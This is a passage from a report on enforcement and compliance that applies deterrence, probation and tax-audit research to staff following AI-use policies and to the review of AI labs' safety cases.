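| 100 | 20% | $80 |
| 160 | 12.5% | $50 |
| 200 | 10% | $40 |
| 1,000 | 2% | $8 |

If 100 people break the rule, each expects to lose $80 to gain $50. Some of them stop, which increases the risk for the rest, and eventually nobody breaks the rule. If 200 people break it, each expects to lose only $40, so breaking it is worthwhile. Others join in, the risk falls further, and eventually all 1,000 are doing it. Both outcomes are stable, and the same staff under the same rule could end up in either one, depending on how many broke it at first.

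The company where everyone breaks the rule sanctions 20 employees every month without reducing violations, while the company where everyone obeys sanctions nobody. The number of punishments is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy works.

*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) describes this process in criminal justice, where common offences can "swamp" the enforcement system and each offender is less likely to be punished because so many others are offending. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) also found that several stable outcomes arise naturally when an enforcer has to set its resources in advance.

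In real workplaces, employees gain different amounts from the same violation. Someone who saves $5 by breaking a rule will obey it if the expected penalty is $8, while someone who saves $500 will break it even if a $400 penalty is certain. Most companies would therefore end up with partial compliance. But investigators at any company can still get more cases than they can handle. One of the Australian operators in the first section had over 1,300 data-leak alerts in a month, and a team with time to check 20 would have seen about 1.5% of them.

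AI labs have an advantage here because few teams train frontier models, so a lab could review all of their safety cases. Automatic alarms could still overwhelm the lab, though. For a containment rule, even the 50 violations in the first row of the table would be far too many.

### One group or one rule at a time

The company in the example could end universal violation in three ways. It could raise its capacity to 125 investigations a month, which would deter all 1,000 employees at once. After people stopped violating the policy, 20 a month would be enough again. It could instead raise the sanction above $2,500. Or it could supply an approved tool good enough that the unapproved one saves less than $8 of effort, in which case people would obey without any change in enforcement.

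Kleiman suggests concentrating enforcement instead. The company announces that all 20 investigations this month will go to one department of 100 people. Even if everyone there breaks the rule, each faces a 20% risk and an expected cost of $80, so they stop. Next month the company moves on to another department, while promising to investigate anyone in the first who starts again, which takes only one investigation per relapse. In theory, this brings all 1,000 people into compliance within ten months with the same 20 investigations a month.

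Kleiman's 2009 post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates the idea with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. The enforcer then announces that if both offend, it will punish Al. Al would now be certain to pay $15 if he broke the rule, so he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and face the same certain penalty, so he obeys too, and the enforcer punishes no one.

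A company can also concentrate its investigations on one rule. If 90 employees put customers' medical records into public chatbots and the company uses all 20 investigations on them, each has a 22% chance of being investigated. This is probably easier to defend than singling out a department, because the company can explain that it chose the rule that prevents the most harm. Either way, staff will notice what the company has stopped investigating, and some will take that as permission.

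Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) argue in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that enforcement achieves more before an illicit market has grown than after. In the example, 20 investigations a month are enough when 50 people break the rule but useless when 500 do. The best time to enforce an AI policy is therefore just after introducing it, provided that staff have had a fair chance to learn it.

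The threat also has to be visible. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) treats behaviour as a response to perceived risk, which may differ from the actual risk. According to *Arrested Development*, a critique of deterrence research, several studies looked for a relationship between the actual and perceived risk of punishment and found none. A company that quietly doubles its investigations should therefore expect little change. Kleiman recommends directly telling the people concerned what the enforcer will not tolerate.

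The best evidence for concentrating enforcement comes from policing. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. *Deterrence*, a review chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes a randomised experiment that roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots", where crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of such policing found significant reductions, and there was no sign that much crime had moved nearby. But these effects are much smaller than the collapse in violations that the Al and Bob example suggests. Displacement may also be a bigger problem for AI policies, because switching from a monitored laptop to a personal phone is easier than moving a drug market.

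### Certainty, speed and severity

Economists and criminologists have long suspected that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The review *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) found that greater police presence consistently deters crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect.

Studies of harsher penalties have found mixed effects on crime, even though some of the penalties were enormous. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for certain serious or violent crimes faced 25 years or more in prison for a third felony. They had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people who had been tried for a second such crime but convicted of a lesser one. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida did not fall noticeably when people turned 18 and faced adult courts.

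A small penalty can work well if it is nearly certain. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of a short jail stay made many people pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty, because detection deters people only if it leads to something unpleasant. Introducing a small penalty seems to deter people much more than increasing one that is already harsh.

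Becker's model can explain this pattern only if offenders like risk. Kleiman suggests instead that many are impulsive and short-sighted, so a distant punishment hardly deters them. Nagin adds that getting caught has other consequences, such as disapproval from friends and family, however light the official penalty. Nagin's explanation seems the most relevant to offices, where many people would hate for their colleagues to learn that they had leaked a client's data, even if the company only sent them on a training course.

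Nagin also narrows the usual claim about certainty to the chance of getting caught, which is what the evidence concerns. There is little evidence on whether punishing everyone who gets caught deters more people. For employers, this supports noticing more violations and responding to each, but not automatic discipline.

Evidence from policing also applies only partly to employers. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Visible patrols matter most for crimes committed in public. Breaking an AI policy at a desk looks more like fraud, so an employer can't assume that a visible security team will deter it as well as police deter street crime.

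Researchers know least about the speed of punishment. Nagin says that few have studied it, partly because it is hard to measure. He adds that even theory gives no clear prediction, because people always prefer to pay a fine later but may want to get other punishments over with. Probation programmes test the effect of speed more directly, though their punishments are certain as well as fast.

### Swift and certain sanctions in Hawaii and elsewhere

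Under ordinary probation in Hawaii, officers missed many violations and often let the others go, until a judge sent the probationer to prison for months or years. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started a programme called HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement), which punished every detected violation quickly and lightly. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes how the programme worked.

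A judge warned each person in open court that every violation would have a consequence. Participants phoned a hotline each weekday to learn whether they had a drug test that day, and new participants averaged about six tests a month instead of one. People who failed a test usually had a hearing within 72 hours and spent a few days in jail, with longer stays for repeated violations. Some judges began with longer jail terms than others, but this made no difference to drug use.

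HOPE also made punishment quicker to administer. Probation officers filled in a two-page form instead of a long report, and hearings averaged less than seven minutes. In an example of Kleiman's concentration strategy, the programme grew gradually, from 35 people to 1,500 over four years, because punishment could stay certain only while violations were rare.

A randomised trial of the HOPE probation programme with 503 people found large benefits after a year. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* reports that 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive, compared with 46% under ordinary probation. By 2015, 28 states had adopted HOPE or a similar programme.

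Researchers then tested the HOPE probation model with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that the benefits mostly disappeared.

| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary probation | Four sites: HOPE | Four sites: ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
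| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| Missed appointments | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |

Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that reviews policy trials, suggests two possible reasons: HOPE may suit Hawaii better than other places, or the original result may have been partly luck. It rules out poor implementation. But CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programmes, notes that some of the four sites didn't hold hearings quickly or select the higher-risk people for whom HOPE was designed. Slow hearings matter because the trial was meant to test swift punishment. Even so, CrimeSolutions found that the sites followed the model fairly closely overall, and it rates the programme "Ineffective".

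*Still HOPEful* (Humphreys and Kilmer, 2020) defends the approach. It points out that the researchers had planned in advance to measure drug use and found that it fell significantly, but that the main article omitted this result. Kilmer had worked with Kleiman on the theory behind concentrated enforcement, so he isn't neutral, but CrimeSolutions confirms the finding, which rests on mouth-swab tests of only 149 people.

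In the four-site trial, HOPE seems to have changed the behaviour that officers watched and punished directly. Participants used drugs less, missed fewer appointments and were more likely to pay their fines. They also had more recorded violations, but they were watched much more closely. HOPE didn't make them significantly less likely to be arrested for new crimes. An employer trying the same approach might reasonably hope to reduce the violations it monitors, but shouldn't expect staff to become more careful with AI in general.

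Office workers also differ from the people in Hawaii, who had an average of 14 previous arrests, and no employer can jail anyone for a weekend. More importantly, a urine test can reveal private drug use from days earlier, but no such test exists for chatbot use on a private phone. An employer could copy the short form, the quick meeting and the small, predictable consequence for violations on its own systems, where it has records. It would first need another way to learn about AI use elsewhere.

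## What have tax authorities learned about audits and warnings?

Tax authorities have learned that people rarely hide income that someone else has already reported. Warnings and audits mostly change what people declare about their other income. Warning letters have small average effects, which may shrink within months. A thorough audit can make people more honest for years, but one that misses things may make them less honest.

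Tax authorities have stronger evidence than employers do because they have run randomised trials on real taxpayers. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of an AI policy, so any lesson for AI rules is an inference from the tax trials.

### Unwilling or unable to cheat?

Danes pay high taxes and evade little, perhaps because they are unusually honest or because they have few opportunities to cheat. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues investigated why in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), using an experiment on a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers.

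In the first year of an experiment, the Danish tax agency thoroughly audited a random half of the taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent warning letters to randomly chosen people in both halves. It told some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Everyone else got no letter. This allowed the researchers to measure how much people had been hiding and how audits and warnings each changed what they declared next.

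Danish taxpayers left out about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that only they could report. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, taxpayers evaded tax on only about 2% of income overall.

Danish tax returns arrive already filled in with figures from employers and banks. A person who wants to hide wages has to change a number the agency already has, while hiding cash from a weekend job only requires leaving a box empty. Having income that no one else reports to the agency predicted evasion much better than age, sex or marital status did.

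Audits and warning letters both led Danish taxpayers to declare more self-reported income. Neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared, because there was almost nothing left to correct. Danes seem to report their income accurately mostly because they are unable to cheat, rather than because they are unwilling to.

The auditors can't have found everything, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income is probably higher than 40%. People who want to hide income may also choose jobs that let them, which would make the opportunity seem to cause more evasion than it does. But neither problem can easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

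### Why visibility matters more than the tax rate

Kleven and colleagues also found that higher tax rates increased evasion, but the effect was small compared with legal responses, such as putting money into a pension. They looked at income levels where the Danish tax rate jumps. Many people report income just below such a level, and the researchers compared how many did so before and after the auditors' corrections. The corrections would move people who had got there by lying but not those who had got there legally.

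An extension of the deterrence model from the previous section can explain both results. Suppose someone hides an amount e, and the detection probability p(e) rises with that amount. If caught, they repay the tax plus a fine of f times the tax. Someone indifferent to risk keeps hiding more until

p(e) + e × p′(e) = 1 / (1 + f)

where p′(e) is how fast the risk rises as they hide more. Suppose the fine equals the evaded tax, so that f is 1 and the right-hand side is 50%. If the risk starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point for every $1,000 hidden, the person hides $22,500 and faces a 27.5% chance of detection. They stop long before the risk reaches 50% because hiding another $1,000 would also endanger the $22,500 they have already hidden.

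The risk of being caught hiding wages is close to 100% from the first dollar, so the same person hides none. The tax rate doesn't appear in the formula because a higher rate increases the gain and the fine by the same proportion.

An employer can use system logs in place of third-party reports, but only if somebody checks them against the rules, as the Danish agency checks tax returns against employers' figures.

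A lab could apply the same idea to its safety cases. If a team says it ran a dangerous-capability test, a reviewer could check the claim against the test's computing records. The team would then have little to gain from exaggerating what it had done. The team's interpretation of the results would still be self-reported, so human reviewers could spend most of their time on that.

The Danish results on legal avoidance suggest that if a deployer's staff can't paste a client's file into a chatbot without leaving a record, they may type in a summary instead. If the rule mentions only files, this discloses the information without breaking the rule.

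### When people get around the records

People can respond to better records by cheating somewhere else. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their declared revenue didn't match other information it held. The firms that amended their returns declared more revenue, but they also raised their declared costs, which were harder to check, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. As a result, the authority collected little more tax.

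Similarly, an employer that starts reading its chatbot logs and sees violations fall by half doesn't know whether staff stopped breaking the rules or moved to their own phones. It would need another measure to find out, such as an anonymous survey before and after.

Third-party reporting can also fail when the third party cooperates with the evader, as the Estonian employers did when they agreed with their staff to report lower wages. An audit of the employee's tax return might not reveal this, since the employer and employee report the same false number.

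Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argue that such agreements break down as firms grow, because any employee might reveal the truth out of spite or guilt, or by mistake. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that the secret gets out that year is about 5% when five people know it and over 99% when 500 do.

By this reasoning, a manager and four analysts could conceal an unapproved chatbot for years, while a large team at a lab would struggle to conceal a skipped safety test. But the calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to speak up. A team of 500 can keep a secret as well as a team of five if everyone's bonus depends on the same launch, or if they all saw what happened to the last person who complained.

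In 1997, Mexico tied workers' future pensions more closely to the wages their employers reported, which gave workers a reason to want accurate records. Todd Kumler, Eric Verhoogen and Judith Frías found that underreporting fell more among younger workers, whose pensions depended most on the new rules.

An employer could try something similar by basing each department's budget for AI tools on its recorded use. A manager who hid the team's use would get less money for better tools. This would not help if the same records also led to punishment, because the manager would be weighing a slightly larger budget against a disciplinary hearing.

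### The Minnesota letters

In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers, promising to examine their next state and federal returns closely. The letter said the department would contact them about discrepancies and might also review earlier years if it found "irregularities". The department then compared changes in these taxpayers' reported income and taxes with those of a control group that got no letter (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*).

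After getting the letter, people with incomes up to $100,000 reported more income and paid more tax. The increases were generally larger among those who had business income and paid estimated tax, which people owe when employers don't withhold enough. In some smaller groups, the letter raised reported income by up to $8,000 and state tax by up to $700. Those figures are probably too high, because among many small groups, a few will show large effects by chance.

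*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod) also found a much stronger response among people with more opportunity to evade. This matches the Danish result, although the two countries have very different tax systems.

The letter didn't work on people with incomes over $100,000. Coleman calls their reaction mixed, with only a slight net effect on taxes. But Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that these taxpayers' reported income fell sharply relative to the control group.

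Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers treated the audit as a negotiation. Tax law leaves room for argument about complicated finances, and an auditor may not find or win every point. Suppose a wealthy taxpayer could defend any tax bill between $40,000 and $50,000. Normally they report $47,000, because a lower figure might attract an audit. Once a warning makes the audit certain, that reason disappears. They report $40,000 as an opening offer and settle at $44,000, so the warning has cost the state $3,000.

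Most rules for deployers' staff leave little to negotiate, since an employee either pasted medical records into the chatbot or did not. A lab's safety case is more like a wealthy person's tax return. The team writing it knows it will be reviewed and understands the model better than the reviewer does, and many of its claims are matters of judgement. The team might leave out a burdensome safeguard, expecting to concede it during review. Guaranteed review could therefore produce weaker first drafts, and a reviewer who judges success by the number of changes won would not notice. Reviewers could discourage this by recording how far the first draft fell short and consulting that record at the team's next review.

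Minnesota's tax department had corrected some people's previous returns during routine processing, and these people reported more income and paid more tax when they then received the examination letter. A warning may be more convincing when it comes from someone who has already spotted a mistake. Warnings at work might therefore be more effective if the employer first tells staff about specific violations it has found, without naming anyone.

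The department also offered 3,448 other taxpayers extra help by telephone. Only 14% of them called, and the offer had no net effect on reported income or taxes. The help was only slightly better than what everyone could get, so this is weak evidence against helplines. Helplines may be more useful for AI rules, because many employees don't know what their employer allows.

Warnings sent to everyone mostly reach people who have little to correct. Coleman cites IRS audits in which the 12% of taxpayers who owed more than $500 in additional tax accounted for 86.5% of all unpaid tax. If AI violations are similarly concentrated, a company-wide email meant for the few people responsible for most of them will annoy many others who are already careful.

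### How much do warnings achieve on average?

Tax authorities have tested letters like Minnesota's in about 40 countries. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combines the results in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Its main sample contains 270 estimates from 53 papers, all measuring the share of people who complied.

In some trials, the control group got no message, so the estimated effect of a threat included the effect of being reminded about tax. In others, the control group got a neutral reminder, which isolated the effect of the threat. Comparing the two designs let Antinyan and Asatryan separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the rest of the message.

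| Message | Share of people who comply |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Neutral reminder | 27.7% |
| Reminder plus moral or other non-threatening content | 29.1% |
| Reminder plus a warning about audits or penalties | 30.9% |

Warnings worked better than appeals to duty, public services or what most people do, including when researchers compared messages within the same trial. But nearly half of a warning's effect came from the reminder it gave. If a company sends a stern email about its AI policy and compliance improves, some of the improvement may come from the reminder rather than the sternness.

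These averages are probably too optimistic. Antinyan and Asatryan found that small, imprecise trials tended to report positive effects, when chance should have scattered their results in both directions. Suspiciously many results also fell just above the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that disappointing trials often go unpublished. Similarly, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that behavioural "nudges" in general had about six times as large an effect in published academic trials as in trials by government nudge units.

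The evidence that the effects of warnings fade is weak. Effects measured more than two months after the message were 1.4 percentage points smaller than earlier ones, a borderline significant difference. The difference fell to 1.2 points and was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for other features of the trials. Few trials followed people long enough to settle the question, and the main sample includes no measurements beyond about a year.

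Still, there is good reason to expect a warning's effect to fade. A warning works by changing how risky people believe it is to break the rule. If an employee breaks the rule the month after a warning and nothing happens, that belief should weaken. An employer that threatens checks should therefore carry some out soon afterwards and tell staff that it has.

In-person visits had larger effects than physical letters, by 2.6 percentage points in one analysis and 5.7 in another, though only 14 of the 270 estimates came from visits. A visit shows the taxpayer that a real person knows about the case. A manager's conversation with an employee about a particular log entry might have a similar advantage over an automatic email.

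The trials' measures of compliance limit how far these results apply to AI. About 60% of the estimates measured whether people paid, and another 20% measured whether they filed a return. More than half of the estimates came from people who had already missed a deadline, so the tax authority knew who they were and often what they owed. The closest equivalents at work are overdue tasks that the employer can see, such as finishing AI training, registering a tool or submitting a safety case. The meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether a warning would stop someone from secretly using a chatbot on a phone.

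### What people learn from being audited

An audit can raise later compliance for several reasons. The person audited discovers that audits really happen and may learn what the rules require. The tax office also learns about the person. If auditors find that someone rents out a flat, that person can't easily leave the rent off next year's return.

But an audit can also lower compliance, because someone who has just been audited may believe that another audit is unlikely for a while. Economists call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought no shell would land in the same place twice. The belief is wrong if the tax office chooses people at random each year, since last year's audit doesn't change this year's chance of being audited.

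In laboratory experiments by Francesco Guala and Luigi Mittone, participants evaded more tax right after an audit. Boris Maciejovsky and colleagues also found this increase, and evasion then gradually returned to its earlier level. Barbara Kastlunger and colleagues concluded that participants evaded more mainly because they misjudged the chance of another audit, rather than to win back the fine they had paid.

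People can also learn that auditors miss violations. Suppose an employee believes that the company has a 10% chance of checking any given month and that a check would find every violation. If the sanction is $400 for each violation, the employee expects each one to cost $40 on average. The company then checks a month in which the employee broke the rule ten times and finds only one violation. The employee may reasonably conclude that a check finds a tenth of violations, which lowers the expected cost to $4 even though the company checks as often as before.

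In laboratory experiments, Matthias Kasper and James Alm varied how much undeclared income an audit uncovered. Participants complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones. They were playing for small sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real life, but its direction is consistent with the example.

Evidence from real taxpayers is similar, though somewhat mixed. Sebastian Beer, Kasper and colleagues studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those who had to pay more tax after an audit reported an estimated 64% more taxable income the next year than they would have without the audit, while those who owed nothing more reported about 15% less.

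The second group must have included honest people and successful cheats. The cheats may have learned that they could get away with it, and some honest people may have learned that they had been more cautious than necessary. The IRS also chose whom to audit, so the researchers had to compare audited people with similar people who weren't audited, and the matches may have been imperfect.

Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw avoided that problem by studying a UK random audit programme covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years. The whole increase came from people whose returns contained errors, so those with clean returns didn't start to cheat. The effect faded faster for income that varies a lot from year to year. The researchers argue that audits work mainly by giving the tax office information, which goes out of date sooner when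 income is unstable.

Together, these studies support thorough audits more firmly than they support fears about auditing honest people. For an employer, shallow checks may be worse than their catch rate suggests, because the violators they miss learn that they can pass an inspection. Suppose 100 people are breaking an AI rule and the company can do either 20 quick checks that each have a 20% chance of finding the violation, or five thorough ones that each have a 90% chance. The quick checks would catch four people on average and the thorough ones 4.5. But the quick checks would also miss 16 of the violators inspected, while the thorough ones would miss about one every two rounds.

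The British results also suggest that the information an employer gains from a check may matter more than the fear it causes. If an investigation reveals that the finance team uses an unapproved tool to summarise contracts, the employer knows what to look for next time and which approved tool to buy. That knowledge will go out of date quickly, because staff change AI tools much more often than landlords change flats. To keep it current, an employer could repeat some checks at random after a few weeks, which would also stop staff from assuming they are safe because they have just been checked.

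## Do people obey rules they regard as fair?

Some people obey a rule even when nobody enforces it, and they seem more willing to if they trust whoever made it. But in the clearest field test, only about a fifth of people paid an unenforced tax in full, and most of the others paid nothing. The evidence that a sense of duty exists is also much stronger than the evidence that an organisation can create one.

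### Reasons to comply besides fear

*Tax Morale* (Luttmer and Singhal, 2014) divides tax morale into five mechanisms. Intrinsic motivation covers pride in being honest and guilt about cheating. Reciprocity means paying taxes in return for what the state provides, or because it treats people fairly. Peer effects arise when people copy others or care what others think of them. Culture consists of norms that last for generations. The last is error, when people misjudge their chance of getting caught or forget a deadline.

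People seem to carry their culture with them. Jason DeBacker, Bradley Heim and Anh Tran used more than 25,000 IRS audits of companies to compare firms that faced the same tax office but had owners from different countries. An average-sized firm whose owner came from a country as corrupt as Nigeria evaded an extra 8% of the tax it owed, compared with a similar firm whose owner came from a country like Sweden. By the same logic, someone who joins an AI lab from a start-up that never documented anything may not take the lab's paperwork seriously at first.

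The British poll tax is a good example of reciprocity breaking down. In 1989–90 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local tax based on property values with one that ignored people's ability to pay. *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2019) finds that evasion then rose sharply. The government abandoned the tax after three years, but the paper finds that evasion remained higher than before the poll tax even under the new property-based tax, particularly in areas where many people had refused to pay the poll tax.

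Unfairness may not explain the whole rise in evasion, because a tax on people is harder to collect than a tax on houses. But that difficulty can't easily explain why evasion continued after the poll tax ended. The more likely reason is that not paying had become normal. Similarly, if an employer replaces an unreasonable AI ban with a sensible policy, staff may keep the habits they formed under the ban.

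Mistaken beliefs about enforcement can raise or lower compliance. In one US survey, people put the chance of getting caught evading tax at about ten times the average audit rate, although the comparison is imperfect because evaders are more likely than average to be audited. People in Peru underestimated enforcement. An employer should therefore find out what its staff believe before it publishes how many violations it detects. If they overestimate the number, publishing it will make them less careful.

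Even so, Luttmer and Singhal regard enforcement as the main reason people pay tax. They don't estimate how much of compliance is due to enforcement, because enforcement and morale affect each other. If enforcement were perfect, people would pay regardless of morale, and without any enforcement, they might conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

Tax morale is also hard to raise through appeals. Austrian households that got a letter calling television registration "a matter of fairness" were no more likely to register than those that got an ordinary letter. Letters in Minnesota and Argentina about what taxes pay for had no significant effect either. *A Field Experiment on Moral Suasion and Tax Compliance* (Torgler, 2012) found that an appeal signed by a local official in Switzerland had hardly any effect.

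Luttmer and Singhal suggest that people form their opinion of the government over a lifetime, so a few lines in a letter can't change it. Employees also judge their employer by how it has treated them, and a paragraph about shared values at the top of an AI policy probably won't change their minds.

Telling people how others behave has worked in at least one case. British taxpayers with overdue bills paid sooner after reading that nine out of ten people pay on time, especially if the letter added that they were in "the very small minority" who had not paid. But a company where most people use shadow AI can't honestly send such a message. If it sent the true figure, employees who obey the rule would only learn that they are unusual.

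### A tax that nobody enforced

Protestants in some parts of Germany are legally required to pay a local church tax of between €5 and €100 a year, depending on their income. The church has the right to check payments against state tax records. *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studied a Bavarian district where the church had never done so. The researchers had access to the records, so they knew what each of 35,603 people owed and what each had paid.

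In 2012, researchers randomly varied the letter that a church in Germany sends its members every year. Among people who got the usual letter, 21% paid at least the tax they owed. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, 92% of those who underpaid paid nothing.

To test whether people paid because they wrongly believed the church would check, the researchers told one group explicitly that it would not. Overall compliance barely changed. Of those who paid at least what they owed, more than half paid exactly that amount. Generosity alone would have produced a wider spread of amounts, so these people seem to have paid because the law required it.

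Other letters made the tax easier to understand, threatened audits or offered rewards. Their effects depended on how people had behaved the year before.

| Letter | Compared with | People who had underpaid | People who had paid in full or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter and clearer | The usual letter | Paid 43% more | No significant change |
| Warning of possible audits | A letter ruling out enforcement | Almost 30% more likely to increase their payment | No significant change |
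| Chance of a cash prize or a thank-you in the newspaper | The shorter letter | 16% less likely to increase their payment | Those who had overpaid gave even more |

The percentages for underpayers look large because so few of them had paid anything. In Dwenger and colleagues' 2014 working paper, the audit warnings reduced the share of tax that these people withheld by only about 3%. The effect was similar whether the letter gave the chance of an audit as 10%, 20% or 50%.

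A more specific threat worked better. The researchers told one group that the church might check half of the people who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. Many people then paid a little over €10, whatever they owed. An employer that announces exactly what it will check can expect a similar response. If it says it reviews only chatbot conversations with attached files, for example, some employees will paste the text instead.

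The rewards may have backfired because they made the tax look voluntary, which pleased people who already thought of their payment as a gift but gave everyone else a reason not to pay. A company that gives prizes for following its AI policy could likewise make the policy look optional to staff.

The experiment also tested whether threats weaken people's sense of duty, as Bruno Frey argued. People who had paid in full before did not significantly reduce their payments when the church threatened audits. In a similar experiment on a Catholic church levy, however, Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found that reminding people that the levy was a legal duty reduced payments among those with only a weak wish to give, but not among those with a strong one. Fines have weakened people's sense of duty in some other settings, but the church experiments suggest that an employer can check on everyone without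 offending its most conscientious staff.

The 21% figure shouldn't be applied to AI rules, where compliance could be higher or lower. Fewer than 9% of the eligible church members attended services, so many may have felt they owed the church nothing. On the other hand, complying cost them only €100 a year, while an employee who obeys an AI ban may lose hours every week. The split between the two groups does carry over, because an average compliance rate can hide a minority who need no supervision and a majority who won't comply without it.

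### Power and trust together

*Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) combines deterrence and tax morale in a "slippery slope" framework. The framework has two factors: power, which is how capable people think the tax authority is of detecting and punishing evasion, and trust, which is their belief that the authority works for the common good. Either can raise compliance, but power produces enforced compliance, in which people pay because evading is too risky, and trust produces voluntary compliance, in which they pay because they feel they should.

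According to the slippery slope framework, trust matters most when an authority has little power. An authority would need only one of the two if it could catch every violator or if everyone trusted it. No real authority is at either extreme, and compliance tends to slip in between, which gives the framework its name.

Kirchler and colleagues describe how distrust and enforcement could reinforce each other. People who distrust the tax office see a routine audit as an accusation and feel entitled to hide money. The office then audits them more thoroughly, which they take as proof that it was already against them. The same could happen at work if a security team begins reading chatbot logs without explaining why. Employees might stop telling the team which tools they use, and if the team responded by monitoring them more closely, they would tell it even less.

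A tax authority's power can also increase trust in it. When honest taxpayers see it catching real cheats, they feel protected. Very low fines may reduce trust by making the authority look weak, and fining someone for misunderstanding an ambiguous rule looks unjust.

*Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance* (Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler, 2010) tested the framework in a laboratory experiment with 120 students. Each student imagined living in a fictional country and owed 1,400 units of tax in each of 20 rounds. The researchers described the country's authorities as trustworthy or not, and as good or bad at catching evaders. In every condition, students had a 10% chance of an audit each round, and those caught evading had to pay the evaded tax plus a fine of the same amount. Evading one unit of tax therefore saved one unit and cost 0.2 units on average, so students who cared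 only about their expected winnings should have paid no tax.

| How the researchers described the authorities | Average payment | Share of tax due |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trustworthy nor powerful | 656 | 47% |
| Trustworthy but weak | 719 | 51% |
| Powerful but untrustworthy | 796 | 57% |
| Trustworthy and powerful | 1,043 | 74% |

Only the combination of trust and power had an average clearly different from the others. Chance could explain the differences among the other three, and the overall effect of trust was borderline significant (p = 0.06).

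In a second experiment, Wahl and colleagues asked 127 self-employed people whether they would cheat on their taxes in Varosia if they had almost no chance of getting caught, for example by claiming a dinner with friends as a business expense. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to cheat averaged 4.7 when the authorities were powerful but untrustworthy, and 3.6 when they were powerful and trustworthy. If the result holds at work, staff who distrust a strict employer will obey the rules on the company laptop and break them on a private phone or anywhere else the company can't look.

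In the second experiment, people cheated more in private on average when a distrusted authority enforced the rules strictly than when it enforced them weakly (4.7 against 4.1), but the difference wasn't significant. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, found the opposite when they put similar questions to 14,509 students. The authority's power reduced willingness to evade tax by about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale even when trust was low. Trust reduced it by about 0.6 when power was low, and both together reduced it by about 1.0.

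In the larger study, power without trust did make students slightly less likely to say they would pay out of duty, while power with trust made them slightly more likely to say so. Both effects were under 0.3 points. Enforcement by an authority people distrust therefore seems to weaken their sense of duty a little, but the fear it creates more than makes up for this.

*A self employed taxpayer experimental study on trust power* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2022) also found that both trust and power raise intended compliance, among 2,786 self-employed people in eleven countries. The participants were real taxpayers, but as in the 44-country study, they only said what they would do in an imaginary place. Participants who have just read that the authorities are fair and helpful can guess which answer the researchers expect. The students in the first experiment played for real money, though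 they earned only €3.70 on average.

### Fairness at work

The evidence from workplaces comes mostly from surveys. In 2005 Tyler and Steven Blader published two studies of employees that compared two explanations for why people follow rules. The "command and control" explanation is that people respond to surveillance and the threat of sanctions. The "self-regulation" explanation is that they want to follow rules, either because they think management has the right to set them or because the rules match their own values. The studies looked at both rule-breaking and adherence to company policy, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*.

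In both studies, self-regulation predicted rule-following better than command and control did. In related research, Tyler found that these attitudes depend mainly on procedural justice, meaning fairness in how an organisation makes and applies its rules. An employer is procedurally just if it listens to people before deciding, treats similar cases alike, stays neutral and gives reasons, even if employees dislike its decisions.

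*Testing the “slippery slope framework” among self-employed taxpayers* (Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2015) surveyed 476 people and similarly found that those who thought the tax system was fair were more willing to pay voluntarily. Trust in the authorities statistically accounted for the link.

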